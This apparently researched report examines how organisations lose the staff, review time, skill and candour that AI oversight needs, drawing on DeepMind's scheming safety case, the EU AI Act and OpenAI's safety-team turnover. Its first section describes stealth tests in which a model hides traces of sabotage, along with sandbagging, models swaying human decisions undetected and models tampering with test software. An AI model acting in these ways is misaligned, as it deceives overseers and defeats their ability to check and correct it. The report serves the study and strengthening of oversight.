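# Human capability in AI safety programmes: how organisations lose the people, attention, skill and candour that oversight depends on

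## What must people be able to do for an AI safety programme to work?

An AI safety programme is the people, rules and routines an organisation uses to find, judge and limit the dangers of its AI systems. Large developers build theirs around three kinds of document. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities are dangerous and what safeguards each requires. "Frontier" refers to the most capable current models. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators in aviation, rail and nuclear energy keep their safety cases up to date for as long as the system runs; AI developers started using them more recently. A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a report published with a model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards.

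All of these documents depend on human work. Someone has to design the test, interpret the result and, if necessary, switch the system off.

### One model from test to release

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published all three kinds of document relevant to its 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro, so outsiders can follow much of that work. Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) compare them in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

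People must first design the test. DeepMind wanted to know whether the model could scheme, meaning covertly pursue goals its developers did not intend. Nobody can measure that directly, so the researchers picked two abilities they thought a scheming model would need: stealth, and situational awareness (knowing what it is and where it is running, and being able to use that knowledge). They wrote five evaluations of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model has to spot an opportunity for sabotage and then delete or alter the traces so that nothing downstream detects the sabotage.

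Next, someone has to interpret the result, because a model can fail such a test for different reasons and get the same score. It may lack the ability, it may lack persistence or skill with tools, or it may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

People must then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. DeepMind's framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a capability becomes dangerous enough to need safeguards, and the company sets alert thresholds to warn of them. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that an experimental version had reached no alert threshold. Based on that judgement, DeepMind assumes that the models it develops before its next regular round of tests will also stay below the Critical Capability Levels.

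Someone also has to approve the release. Under a version of the framework published a few months after the model card, DeepMind releases a model externally only after judging the assessment against these levels acceptable. Barrett and colleagues were unsure whether the safety case played any part in that decision for Gemini 2.5; the case may have been only a piece of research.

Once a model is in use, people must still monitor it, investigate incidents and stop it if necessary. Public documentation of these tasks is sparse. DeepMind's safety case for using the model inside the company relies on "default oversight" by humans, but does not define what the reviewers do, who can approve an action, how fast anyone can intervene, who handles a problem next or how the off switch works.

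### Having the job and being able to do it

An organisation can fill every one of these posts and still be unable to do the work. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, gives a small-scale example in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*: teams that must document competent human oversight point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. A chart shows who holds the role, but not whether that person would recognise a wrong output. Written procedures and counts of safety staff have the same weakness.

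At a workshop in June 2024, Missy Cummings of George Mason University described humans who could oversee autonomous vehicles but could not intervene in time to prevent a crash (proceedings in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management*, 2025). Those vehicles nominally had a "human in the loop", and Cummings complained that people use the phrase without defining it.

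A sharper definition of what is missing comes from Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*. They use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look supervised although the reviewer has no practical capacity to judge independently. A reviewer, on their account, needs five things, which one can call the conditions of real review:

- expertise, to recognise an error on seeing it
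- time, to look for one
- evidence, meaning the primary material and where it came from
- authority, to change or halt what is about to happen
- protection by the organisation, so that using the authority does not cost the reviewer dearly

The two researchers, at least one of them at the Technical University of Munich, synthesise earlier research in a perspective paper and do not estimate how common fictional oversight is. The list is therefore best used as a checklist, and it is useful because a reviewer can have four of the five items and still fail.

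Suppose a reviewer has to sign off the release of a model. She knows the field, has a week, and can block the launch without anyone holding it against her. But she receives only a summary stating that the model failed eleven tests of situational awareness. She signs, because eleven failures look like solid evidence that the model lacks the ability. Had she seen the tests themselves, she would have noticed that nine of them require the model to realise the same thing, that it cannot finish a task without editing a configuration file. The reviewer is invented, but these are real tests from DeepMind. Barrett and colleagues estimated that the eleven amount to about three truly distinct tests, which they could do because DeepMind had published its evaluations.

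Her signature would look the same in the records as one given after a proper review. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that reviewers may approve most outputs unchanged because the model is strong or because the review is ceremonial, and that nobody can tell which from the approvals alone. They want organisations to set a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions, make one named person responsible for safety from end to end, and decide in advance which failures will halt a release.

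### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes part of this a legal duty. Its rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for biometrics, hiring, education, migration and access to essential services, as well as AI inside products already covered by safety law. General-purpose models are covered in a separate chapter, so the oversight rules do not directly govern a laboratory's decision to release a model like Gemini. The rules still set out what a legislature thinks an overseer must be able to do.

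The Act divides the work between providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseers must be in a position to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
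- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- bring it to a halt in a safe state, with a "stop" button or something similar

For remote biometric identification, the law also bars a deployer from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to police, migration, border and asylum uses where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

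Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support (activeMind.legal, *Article 26*). Under the article's next paragraph, deployers may decide how to organise their own resources for this purpose.

Of the five conditions, the two articles explicitly cover expertise and authority. They partly cover evidence, since an overseer who must interpret the output needs information to interpret it with. Neither article mentions time or protection from reprisal, unless "support" is read to include them. Probably more serious is that the articles list what an overseer must have but do not require anyone to check a year later that the overseer still has it. A deployer could train a reviewer once, send her far more cases than she can read, and still be able to argue to a regulator that it had complied.

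The European Union relaxed its general duty on staff knowledge of AI in 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote Article 4, which covers "AI literacy". Firms previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of it. They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The legislators reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every kind of firm and burdened small ones most. The regulation left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged, so Article 26's competence requirement still applies to high-risk systems.

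It does not apply yet, however. Both articles were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July, as the National Law Review reported. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private firm may therefore run an older system for years without any duty under Article 26 to appoint a competent overseer.

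### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

Without a legal test of competence, outsiders have to judge a developer's oversight from what the developer publishes. Barrett and colleagues tried this with DeepMind's safety case. Their paper came from two AI governance groups, SaferAI and an Arcadia Impact taskforce, and from City St George's, University of London. The six team members each worked about a day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They had backgrounds in safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluation, though for some this was their first safety case.

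The team used Assurance 2.0, a method that breaks a safety case into claims, the arguments that connect them and the supporting evidence. Reviewers then search for "defeaters", specific reasons why a step might not hold. Robin Bloomfield co-wrote both the method and the paper. The members first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. Two of them then took one branch of the argument each and criticised each other's findings, and the team sketched ways the model could cause severe harm. They finished with three counter-cases, structured arguments for why the conclusion does not follow. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was *not* safe to deploy, to correct for the confirmation bias of people who write their own safety case.

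DeepMind argues that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. The first claim depends on human oversight. If ordinary supervision of employees stops all but the most skilled saboteurs, a model under similar supervision would need comparable skill to get past it.

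Barrett and colleagues found this reliance on oversight unjustified. DeepMind had labelled the supporting evidence "threat modelling and examples", but they found only a short paragraph with an analogy to human staff. They gave two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed erroneous code, sent the market more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both events required only access to a privileged channel and a failure of the ordinary checks, without any stealth.

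CrowdStrike is a stronger example than Knight Capital. The reviewers counted harm as severe if it reached a billion dollars of losses, a hundred deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital lost less than a billion dollars, while the CrowdStrike incident caused an estimated $2 billion or more of losses in the United Kingdom alone. Both were accidents, so they are better evidence of how easily a bad change can pass ordinary controls than of how often a saboteur would be caught.

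The comparison with employees has other weaknesses. AI systems work faster than staff, many copies share the same flaws, and together they can produce more than people can review. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed human decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without detection. If AI helps write the software used to monitor and log AI activity, the oversight is no longer independent of AI.

Another objection is that DeepMind's evidence consists almost entirely of tests on the product. Barrett and colleagues argue that a safety case for deploying a system capable of severe harm also needs evidence about the organisation, for four reasons. Developers keep updating models, so a result for one version may not hold for the next. The testing software may be faulty, or the model may have tampered with it. Test scores don't show whether the company will keep its oversight in place under commercial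 pressure. Finally, the people who run and interpret the tests must be competent. Other safety-critical industries require proof of competence for safety roles, but the reviewers know of no comparable framework for AI safety evaluation.

They illustrate this last point with two admissions in DeepMind's work, that its human baselines "should be taken with a pinch of salt" and that some thresholds were "somewhat arbitrary". They think a competence process should have caught these problems before anyone used the results as safety evidence. This seems a little harsh, since a competent researcher would also flag a weak baseline. But their larger complaint still holds. The safety case contains no evidence about the competence of the people behind it, so readers cannot tell how good they are.

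DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and had the chance to comment on a draft near the end, but the review includes no reply from the company. DeepMind's own paper had already listed several of the same doubts, including that people may trust AI more than they trust colleagues and that firms may supervise it less to save money. DeepMind still expected the case to hold for the near future. The reviewers do not claim that severe harm will occur, and they praise the case as unusually explicit. They also judge it by the standard of a deployment decision, which is too strict if DeepMind meant it as research.

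A company with capable people can still lose what they provide, in five ways. It loses people when the few who understand a test or a system leave. It loses attention when reviewers receive more decisions than they can check, and skill when machines do most of the checking for them. It loses candour when staff who see a danger keep quiet, or speak up and find that nobody acts. Finally, it loses the link between procedure and decision when staff still complete the safety case but managers decide without it.

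## What happens when only a few people hold the knowledge?

When an evaluator or a head of safety leaves an AI company, the replacement has to come from a small field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that technical AI safety research employed the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff that year, and policy, governance and advocacy about 500, up from 300 and 100 in 2022.

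McAleese listed the organisations he knew of, 70 technical ones and 49 others, and judged the size of each from its team page, LinkedIn and published research. He described the last step as an intuitive guess. At the large companies he counted only teams that work full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. His estimates were 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

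Readers of McAleese's post thought he had missed a lot of people. One put DeepMind's safety team above 40. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put its technical staff at 18, where McAleese had 10. Some researchers work on safety without calling it that, and the list left out a number of Chinese groups. Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had gone up since his 2022 post, took this as a sign that he kept finding people he had missed, and suggested that the true number might be 50 to 100 per cent higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical staff. McAleese replied that part of the rise came from his newer model, which inflates the early years by assuming that each organisation always had its present size. He probably did undercount, but the rise in his past figures is weak evidence of how many people he missed.

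Extrapolating the 21 per cent annual growth that McAleese fitted to technical staff gives a figure of about 730 for 2026. In the spring of 2026, fellowships, the training programmes through which many researchers enter the field, looked set to turn out 2,000 people or more within the year, nearly twice the total number of people McAleese had counted. But employers lack the experienced researchers to supervise them, so they look for candidates who need little supervision, and few newcomers qualify. An organisation that loses its senior evaluator and hires three juniors may still have nobody who can tell them when a test is broken.

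Government bodies draw on the same pool. McAleese put the UK's AI Security Institute at 75 people (50 technical, 25 on governance), the EU's AI Office at 50, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at ten. These are guesses from 2025 by the same method, and any of them could be well off. Even if CAISI had twice as many people as he estimated, one resignation would remove a twentieth of its staff and perhaps its only specialist in a subject.

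### The truck factor

A headcount doesn't show who knows what. Software engineers measure this with the truck factor, the smallest number of people whose departure would leave a project unable to continue, judged by a stated criterion. The name comes from a grim joke about how many developers a truck would have to hit to stop the project.

Avelino, Passos, Hora and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, worked out how to estimate it automatically from a project's version history, the record of who changed which file. For each developer and each file, their program computes a degree of authorship:

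3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, DL is the number of changes the developer made to it, and AC is the number of changes other people made. Suppose one developer created a file and changed it ten times, and a colleague then changed it twenty times. The creator scores about 5.05 and the colleague about 5.80. The program counts a developer as an author if they score at least 3.293 and more than 75 per cent of the highest score for that file, so it counts both developers as authors here.

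It then removes the developer who is an author of the most files, and repeats this until more than half the files have no author left. The number of developers removed is the truck factor.

Avelino and colleagues ran the program on 133 popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. In 65 per cent of them the truck factor was one or two. They then asked developers from 67 of the projects whether the results were right. In 84 per cent of the usable answers, developers agreed at least partly with the program's list of main authors, but only 53 per cent did so with the truck factor. So the method is better at finding who wrote the code than at predicting whether the project would stop without them. This makes sense, because a newcomer can often learn a file by reading it.

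The same idea applies to an AI safety programme, with tasks in place of files. Suppose an evaluation group has six people and eight essential tasks, such as running the test for biological weapons knowledge or judging whether a model underperformed on purpose.

| Task | People who can do it |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 |
| B | 1 |
| C | 1, 3 |
| D | 2 |
| E | 2, 3 |
| F | 4, 5, 6 |
| G | 4 |
| H | 5, 6 |

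The worst pair to lose is 1 and 2, who would take A, B and D with them. If person 3 leaves as well, C and E also go, and five of the eight tasks have nobody. By the criterion of more than half, the truck factor is three. (With six people one can check every combination. The shortcut of always removing the busiest person can overshoot: once 1 and 2 have gone, the other four cover two tasks each, and if the program breaks the tie by removing 4, it will need a fourth or even a fifth departure.)

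Tasks B, D and G depend on one person each, so the group loses a task as soon as person 1, 2 or 4 resigns, and three is less comfortable than it sounds. This is key-person dependence, where only one or a few people can do an essential task. Half the code may be a sensible threshold for a software project. In a safety programme, if G is the only test for a dangerous capability, losing G alone should be enough to hold up a release.

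Suppose each person has a 20 per cent chance of leaving within a year, independently of the others. The group keeps all its tasks only if people 1, 2 and 4 all stay (probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512) and at least one of 5 and 6 stays (probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96). If those conditions hold, A, C, E and F are safe too. The probability that both hold is 0.512 × 0.96, or about 0.49, so the chance of losing at least one task within the year is about 51 per cent. The chance of losing more than half the tasks is below 1 per cent.

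A little cross-training would remove most of this risk. If person 3 learns tasks B and D, and person 5 learns task G, at least two people will be able to do every task.

| Chance that each person leaves within a year | At least one task lost | At least one task lost, with the three backups | More than half the tasks lost, without backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 51% | 17% | 0.9% |
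| 30% | 69% | 34% | 3.2% |

The training cut the yearly risk from 51 to 17 per cent but left the truck factor at three, so a manager who tracked only the truck factor would see no benefit. For safety work, it makes more sense to list the essential tasks and count the people who can do each one.

The calculation's weakest assumption is that people leave independently. Colleagues follow a departing manager they like, or quit over the same decision. In the extreme case, there is a 20 per cent chance that all six leave together, and otherwise they all stay. The chance of losing at least one task drops to 20 per cent, but any loss takes all eight tasks at once. If departures were independent, the chance of all six leaving in a year would be about one in 15,600. Backups inside the same team give no protection when everyone leaves together.

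### Why documents do not replace people

Writing down what experts know helps reduce key-person dependence, but some of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and have not fully written it down.

For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed people who had designed nuclear weapons at American laboratories. The field had strong reasons to keep good records, and the designers had equations, drawings and large computer programs. But the programs simplified the physics, so someone had to judge when to trust the output. Designers learned to do this by working alongside experienced colleagues and by seeing whether test explosions matched their predictions.

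The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi also compared national programmes. Most countries that came later took longer to build a bomb than the Manhattan Project had, although they knew that it could be done and some had detailed information about how. If the written knowledge were enough, they should have been faster. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped and nobody trained successors, nuclear weapons would be partly "uninvented", and anyone who started again would have to reinvent much of the craft. They did not claim that the loss would be permanent.

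The comparison between countries is at most suggestive, because the Manhattan Project had enormous resources and several of its successors were short of money, staff or fissile material, any of which could explain a delay. The interviews are stronger evidence, although experts have some incentive to describe their skill as hard to replace.

A later American case is easier to interpret. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in several nuclear warheads, including the W76, which the US Navy carries on its submarines. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee stopped making it in 1989. When the government decided to refurbish the W76, it needed a new supply. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of how the plant made Fogbank in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who knew the process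 had retired or left. Difficulty making Fogbank again delayed the refurbishment by about a year and cost an extra $69 million.

The Los Alamos laboratory published its own account the same year. Engineers had reconstructed the historical process, but the new material had defects. They eventually found that the material needed a particular impurity, which had been present in the original ingredients but was removed by a modern cleaning step. Better records or calls to retired workers would have saved time, but neither would have given the answer, because the original workers had not known that the impurity mattered. The process worked as long as the plant kept running it in the same way. Keeping a capability in use therefore preserves things that its own experts could not have told a successor.

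AI companies are in a much better position in one respect, because an evaluation consists largely of code that a new employee can rerun with a command. But the code does not contain the judgement of someone who has watched many models attempt the test. The same failing score can have several causes, as with DeepMind's stealth tests, and an evaluator who has seen each of them can probably tell them apart more quickly than someone who has only the score and the manual.

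AI also changes much faster than warhead design. A test that was informative for one generation of models may be too easy for the next, and then the know-how around it loses its value even if nobody leaves. Losing a specialist is therefore less serious in one way, since some of what she knew would soon have been out of date. But a handbook goes out of date just as fast, so the company still needs people who can design the next test.

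### The safety teams OpenAI closed

Journalists covering OpenAI have traced where some of this knowledge went. In 2023 the company announced its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than humans, and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) reports that OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left.

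Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI in April 2024, told a Fortune reporter that August that the company had had about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, and that only about 16 were left. He did not think the people who left had coordinated, but that they were "sort of individually giving up". Departures can cluster without any agreement when many people react separately to the same change in a company. The figures are one critic's recollection, but the OpenAI spokesperson's reply, as reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), gave no others.

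Kokotajlo also said that some of those who stayed had moved to other teams, where they could work on similar projects. A company can keep much of a team's knowledge after closing the team if its members continue related work elsewhere in the company. It can also lose that knowledge while the team still exists in name, if everyone who understood the work leaves.

The AGI Readiness team, which advised OpenAI on whether the company and the outside world were prepared for AGI, came next. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024. In his farewell message, reproduced in Obsolete's *End of an Era*, he said that the team's economists were moving under the company's new chief economist, that the other staff were moving to various teams, and that he was working with Joshua Achiam to transfer some projects to a new Mission Alignment team. Fortune (2024) noted that he did not specify which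 teams the other staff would join.

This was a considerate handover, because the leader named a recipient for some of the work and could explain it in person. But OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment in February 2026, after 16 months, and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist. By mid-August he had also left the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Any project that Brundage had passed to Achiam would by then have needed another new owner, with neither of the people who arranged the first transfer still at OpenAI.

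Johannes Heidecke's departure in July 2026 was probably a bigger loss for the running of the safety programme. He had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and became head of safety systems in 2024, succeeding Lilian Weng, who later joined another AI company. His work covered model alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain temporarily took over Heidecke's job. The Next Web counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead.

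Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had also left by mid-August, after less than a year. Judging only by time in the job, she took less knowledge of the company with her than Heidecke, who left after five years. Press reports tend to list such exits together without showing which tasks now have nobody to do them.

The people who run OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its frontier safety framework, have changed even more often. Aleksander Madry led the Preparedness team after its creation in 2023, until the company moved him to research on reasoning in mid-2024, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). A later head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, helped prepare a successor to the framework and then switched to healthcare applications. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that when he stepped down, a spokesperson said OpenAI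 had put all governance of this kind under its Safety Advisory Group, a committee chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. Dylan Scandinaro came from Anthropic to lead Preparedness in February 2026. By the end of July he had moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

Agarwal also left OpenAI in July, though she may have given up the committee's chair before then. Even so, in about one month the company lost its head of safety systems and a former leader of its safety teams, and reassigned its head of Preparedness. If these three had been each other's backups, the company had no backup left for any of them.

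The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and given its subjects, including biological and cyber risks, to senior staff in existing teams. A spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the research leaders for each area all reported to Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, first covered the story without asking OpenAI for comment, and the outlet later admitted that it should have. She points out that the two sides agree that the work is divided by subject but disagree about whether a group organised like that is still a team.

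A few weeks later, in September, OpenAI rated its model Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the first time it had given any model that level. It said it had delayed parts of the development and launch while it strengthened the protections. The rating is evidence that some staff could still recognise a dangerous capability after the July changes, but it is weaker evidence of how well the remaining staff could judge a less obvious case.

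### Embedded safety staff or an independent team

Chen's memo defended the new structure as a way to involve safety staff earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches. A separate team often sees a model only when it is nearly finished, and by then any serious objection means a delay. Someone who works alongside the people training the model can object while it is still easy to change.

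Research on tacit knowledge supports seating evaluators with developers, because it suggests that people learn judgement by working next to those who have it. Evaluators would hear about things that may never get into a report, such as a training run that behaved strangely in its second week. Developers would also learn from evaluators, so more people would be able to notice a problem.

Critics reply, in The Next Web's summary, that a safety team inside research is less independent and has less leverage to delay or block a product. If the same manager is responsible for finishing the model and for the people who test it, an evaluator who asks for another month is asking her own boss to miss a deadline. Embedding a safety team in research tends to improve the evidence available to reviewers but put at risk their authority and protection, which real review also requires.

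Spreading people across product groups can also create key-person dependence. If the six people in the example above moved into six product groups, persons 5 and 6, who used to cover for each other on task H, would have different managers and deadlines. After a year, each might know only their own group's version of the task. H would nominally still have two people, but each group would have only one, and the chance of losing the task in a given group would rise from 4 per cent to 20 per cent.

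An organisation can also lose its overview of the risks. A model's skill at hacking and its ability to act alone for long periods may each look tolerable to the specialist concerned, even if the combination does not. Constantin complained that under OpenAI's arrangement no single team now held the whole picture. OpenAI answered that all the research leaders report to Jain. That deals with coordination, but it makes the overview depend heavily on one person, who had taken over as interim head of safety systems only that July.

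Independent safety teams hear about things late, developers can treat them as an obstacle to get around, and they concentrate knowledge. Superalignment was a distinct team with prominent leaders, and it ended less than a month after they left. A company could place safety staff in the development groups and also keep a smaller central group that has an overview of the work, can delay a release and reports to someone outside those groups. This would require more people, and the field has few senior staff to spare.

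Neither Chen's case nor the critics' reply, as reported, compares how many problems each arrangement catches, so the choice depends on why one thinks reviewers usually fail. Embedding them is the better remedy if they mostly fail because they learn too little too late, but it makes matters worse if they mostly fail because they cannot delay a launch. For decisions about whether to release a dangerous model, being unable to delay the launch seems the more serious risk, because extra information does not help a reviewer who has no power to act on it.

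Hiring outsiders does not avoid the shortage either. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deceptive behaviour, agreed in November 2026 to place a six-person team inside OpenAI for four months. Six people is almost a third of the full-time staff McAleese estimated Apollo had a year earlier.

### Is the turnover ordinary?

People change jobs often in technology companies, so a list of departures can make normal turnover look like a collapse. Some departures may even help. One unnamed source told Axios that the wave of executive departures at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 was a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. That group included the heads of revenue and operations, so the remark is weak evidence about safety staff in particular.

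Obsolete counted 29 people at OpenAI who co-wrote four papers with Brundage in 2019 and 2020, and found that five were still there in October 2024. Obsolete concedes that five years is a very long time in a startup, and the count may include some people twice. Taken at face value, it corresponds to about 30 per cent leaving each year. That may well be normal for the industry, but at that rate a group without backups has a 69 per cent chance of losing at least one essential task within a year (bottom row of the table above).

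Those who defend turnover also point out that people take their knowledge with them when they change employer. Scandinaro brought experience from Anthropic to OpenAI. Brundage left OpenAI partly because he wanted to publish more freely, and the public may now learn more from him than it did when he worked there. In a field this small, movement between companies, nonprofits and governments is one of the main ways good methods spread.

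General expertise, such as how to design a test or argue about risk, remains useful when someone changes employer. Knowledge of a particular company's systems transfers less well. It includes what each monitoring tool misses, why a threshold is set where it is, and whom to call when an agent misbehaves at night. Much of this is confidential, and little of it is useful elsewhere. A resignation can therefore benefit the field while leaving the former employer with a test nobody understands. The same holds for dismissals, such as those of three safety researchers in October 2026, which OpenAI attributed to a breach of its rules on sensitive information and not to their safety advocacy (ETV Bharat, *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'*, 2026).

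Sometimes an expert who left comes back. Madry left OpenAI in May 2026 and announced his return in October, saying that AI progress had entered a different regime and that safety had to become a central priority. Infobae noted that OpenAI was regaining someone with direct experience of Preparedness just as it faced its first model rated Critical. But he had last led that team in mid-2024, before Candela helped prepare the next version of the framework. His new job is also different. La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, asked him back to work on the pace of AI progress and what it should mean for the company's strategy. Madry has experience judging the risks, but he would have to learn the current tests from whoever runs them now.

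## How many decisions can human reviewers check?

An organisation that keeps all its experts can still give them more to check than they have time for. Reviewers in an AI safety programme read code changes, check records flagged by a monitoring tool, and approve or refuse the actions of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks, for instance by running commands on a computer). AI now produces much of this material. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. It also quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who admits that he barely looks at raw code any more.

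### Review load

Review load is the review time that incoming decisions require, divided by the review time available. Suppose six reviewers each have five hours a day for review after meetings and other work, or 1,800 minutes in total. If each decision takes four minutes to review properly, they can review 450 a day, and the load is 1 when 450 arrive.

Now suppose 800 decisions arrive each day. They need 3,200 minutes of review, so the load is 1.78. If the reviewers keep to four minutes each, the backlog grows by 350 decisions a day, and after a five-day week the team is almost four working days behind. If they finish every decision the day it arrives, the time for each falls to 2.25 minutes. To spend four minutes on each decision without a backlog, the organisation would need eleven reviewers.

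People notice a backlog and complain about it, but a hurried review leaves the same signature in the records as a careful one. A manager who tracks only the backlog will therefore tend to push reviewers to read less.

Delays begin well before the load reaches 1, because work arrives unevenly and a quiet hour in the morning cannot be saved for the afternoon. The simplest queue has one reviewer who takes decisions in order, arrivals at random moments, and review times that vary widely around their average (in the standard model, they follow an exponential distribution). On average, a new decision then finds load/(1 − load) others ahead of it, counting the one under review. Each takes one average review time to clear, so

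average wait = load / (1 − load) review times

At a load of 80 per cent, the wait is 4 times the review time, and at 95 per cent it is 19 times. The table gives these waits in minutes for four-minute reviews, and also shows the wait if six reviewers share one queue.

| Load | One reviewer | Six reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 90% | 36 minutes | 5 minutes |
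| 95% | 76 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 99% | 6.6 hours | 65 minutes |

Sharing a queue helps a great deal, but only if any reviewer can take any decision. When only one person can judge a certain kind of test, those tests form a separate queue, so key-person dependence causes delays even when nobody leaves. Real waits are probably longer than these, because requests bunch up before deadlines. The formula does not apply above a load of 1, because the queue keeps growing.

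### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents a rise in the number of code changes submitted for review at an unnamed mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to code, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes into the product. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

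More developers were contributing by then too, so the total volume rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each of them roughly doubled. The amount each had to read probably grew by more than that, because the median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

The company didn't solve this by hiring more people. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with at least one human-written review comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Approvals without a comment stayed at about half.

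Because the total grew so much, the shares hide what happened to the numbers. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were about 310 in April 2026. People commented on 39 of the 100, and later on 65 of the 310. They silently approved about 50, and later 155. The number that no human reviewed went from 11 to 99. Commented reviews thus grew only slightly faster than the number of reviewers, which fits another of the study's findings, that the median reviewer wrote about three a month throughout. The amount of visibly careful review per person hardly changed, and the extra load went into silent approvals or bypassed people altogether. (A silent approval is not always a careless one. Sometimes a reviewer reads a good change and has nothing to add.)

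The usual measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. He and colleagues explain why these figures cannot show that review held up. The merge rate measures how many changes pass review, and the company had changed its review process. The revert share is a fraction of a fast-growing total, so it can stay flat while the number of bad changes rises. Developers also revert a change only after somebody notices a fault, so a hidden security hole or code that nobody can maintain may never lead to a revert. The researchers conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

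The flat rates could also mean that the reviews that disappeared had not been catching much, which may be true for ordinary software. But the concern in a safety programme is rare, severe errors, and one act of sabotage among 10,000 changes would not noticeably change a revert rate.

The study covered one company, which had unlimited AI tools and a boss who wanted results, so the researchers treat its gain in output as an upper bound. Review has declined elsewhere too. Bodkin and colleagues found more code and fewer human review comments per line in leading open-source AI projects.

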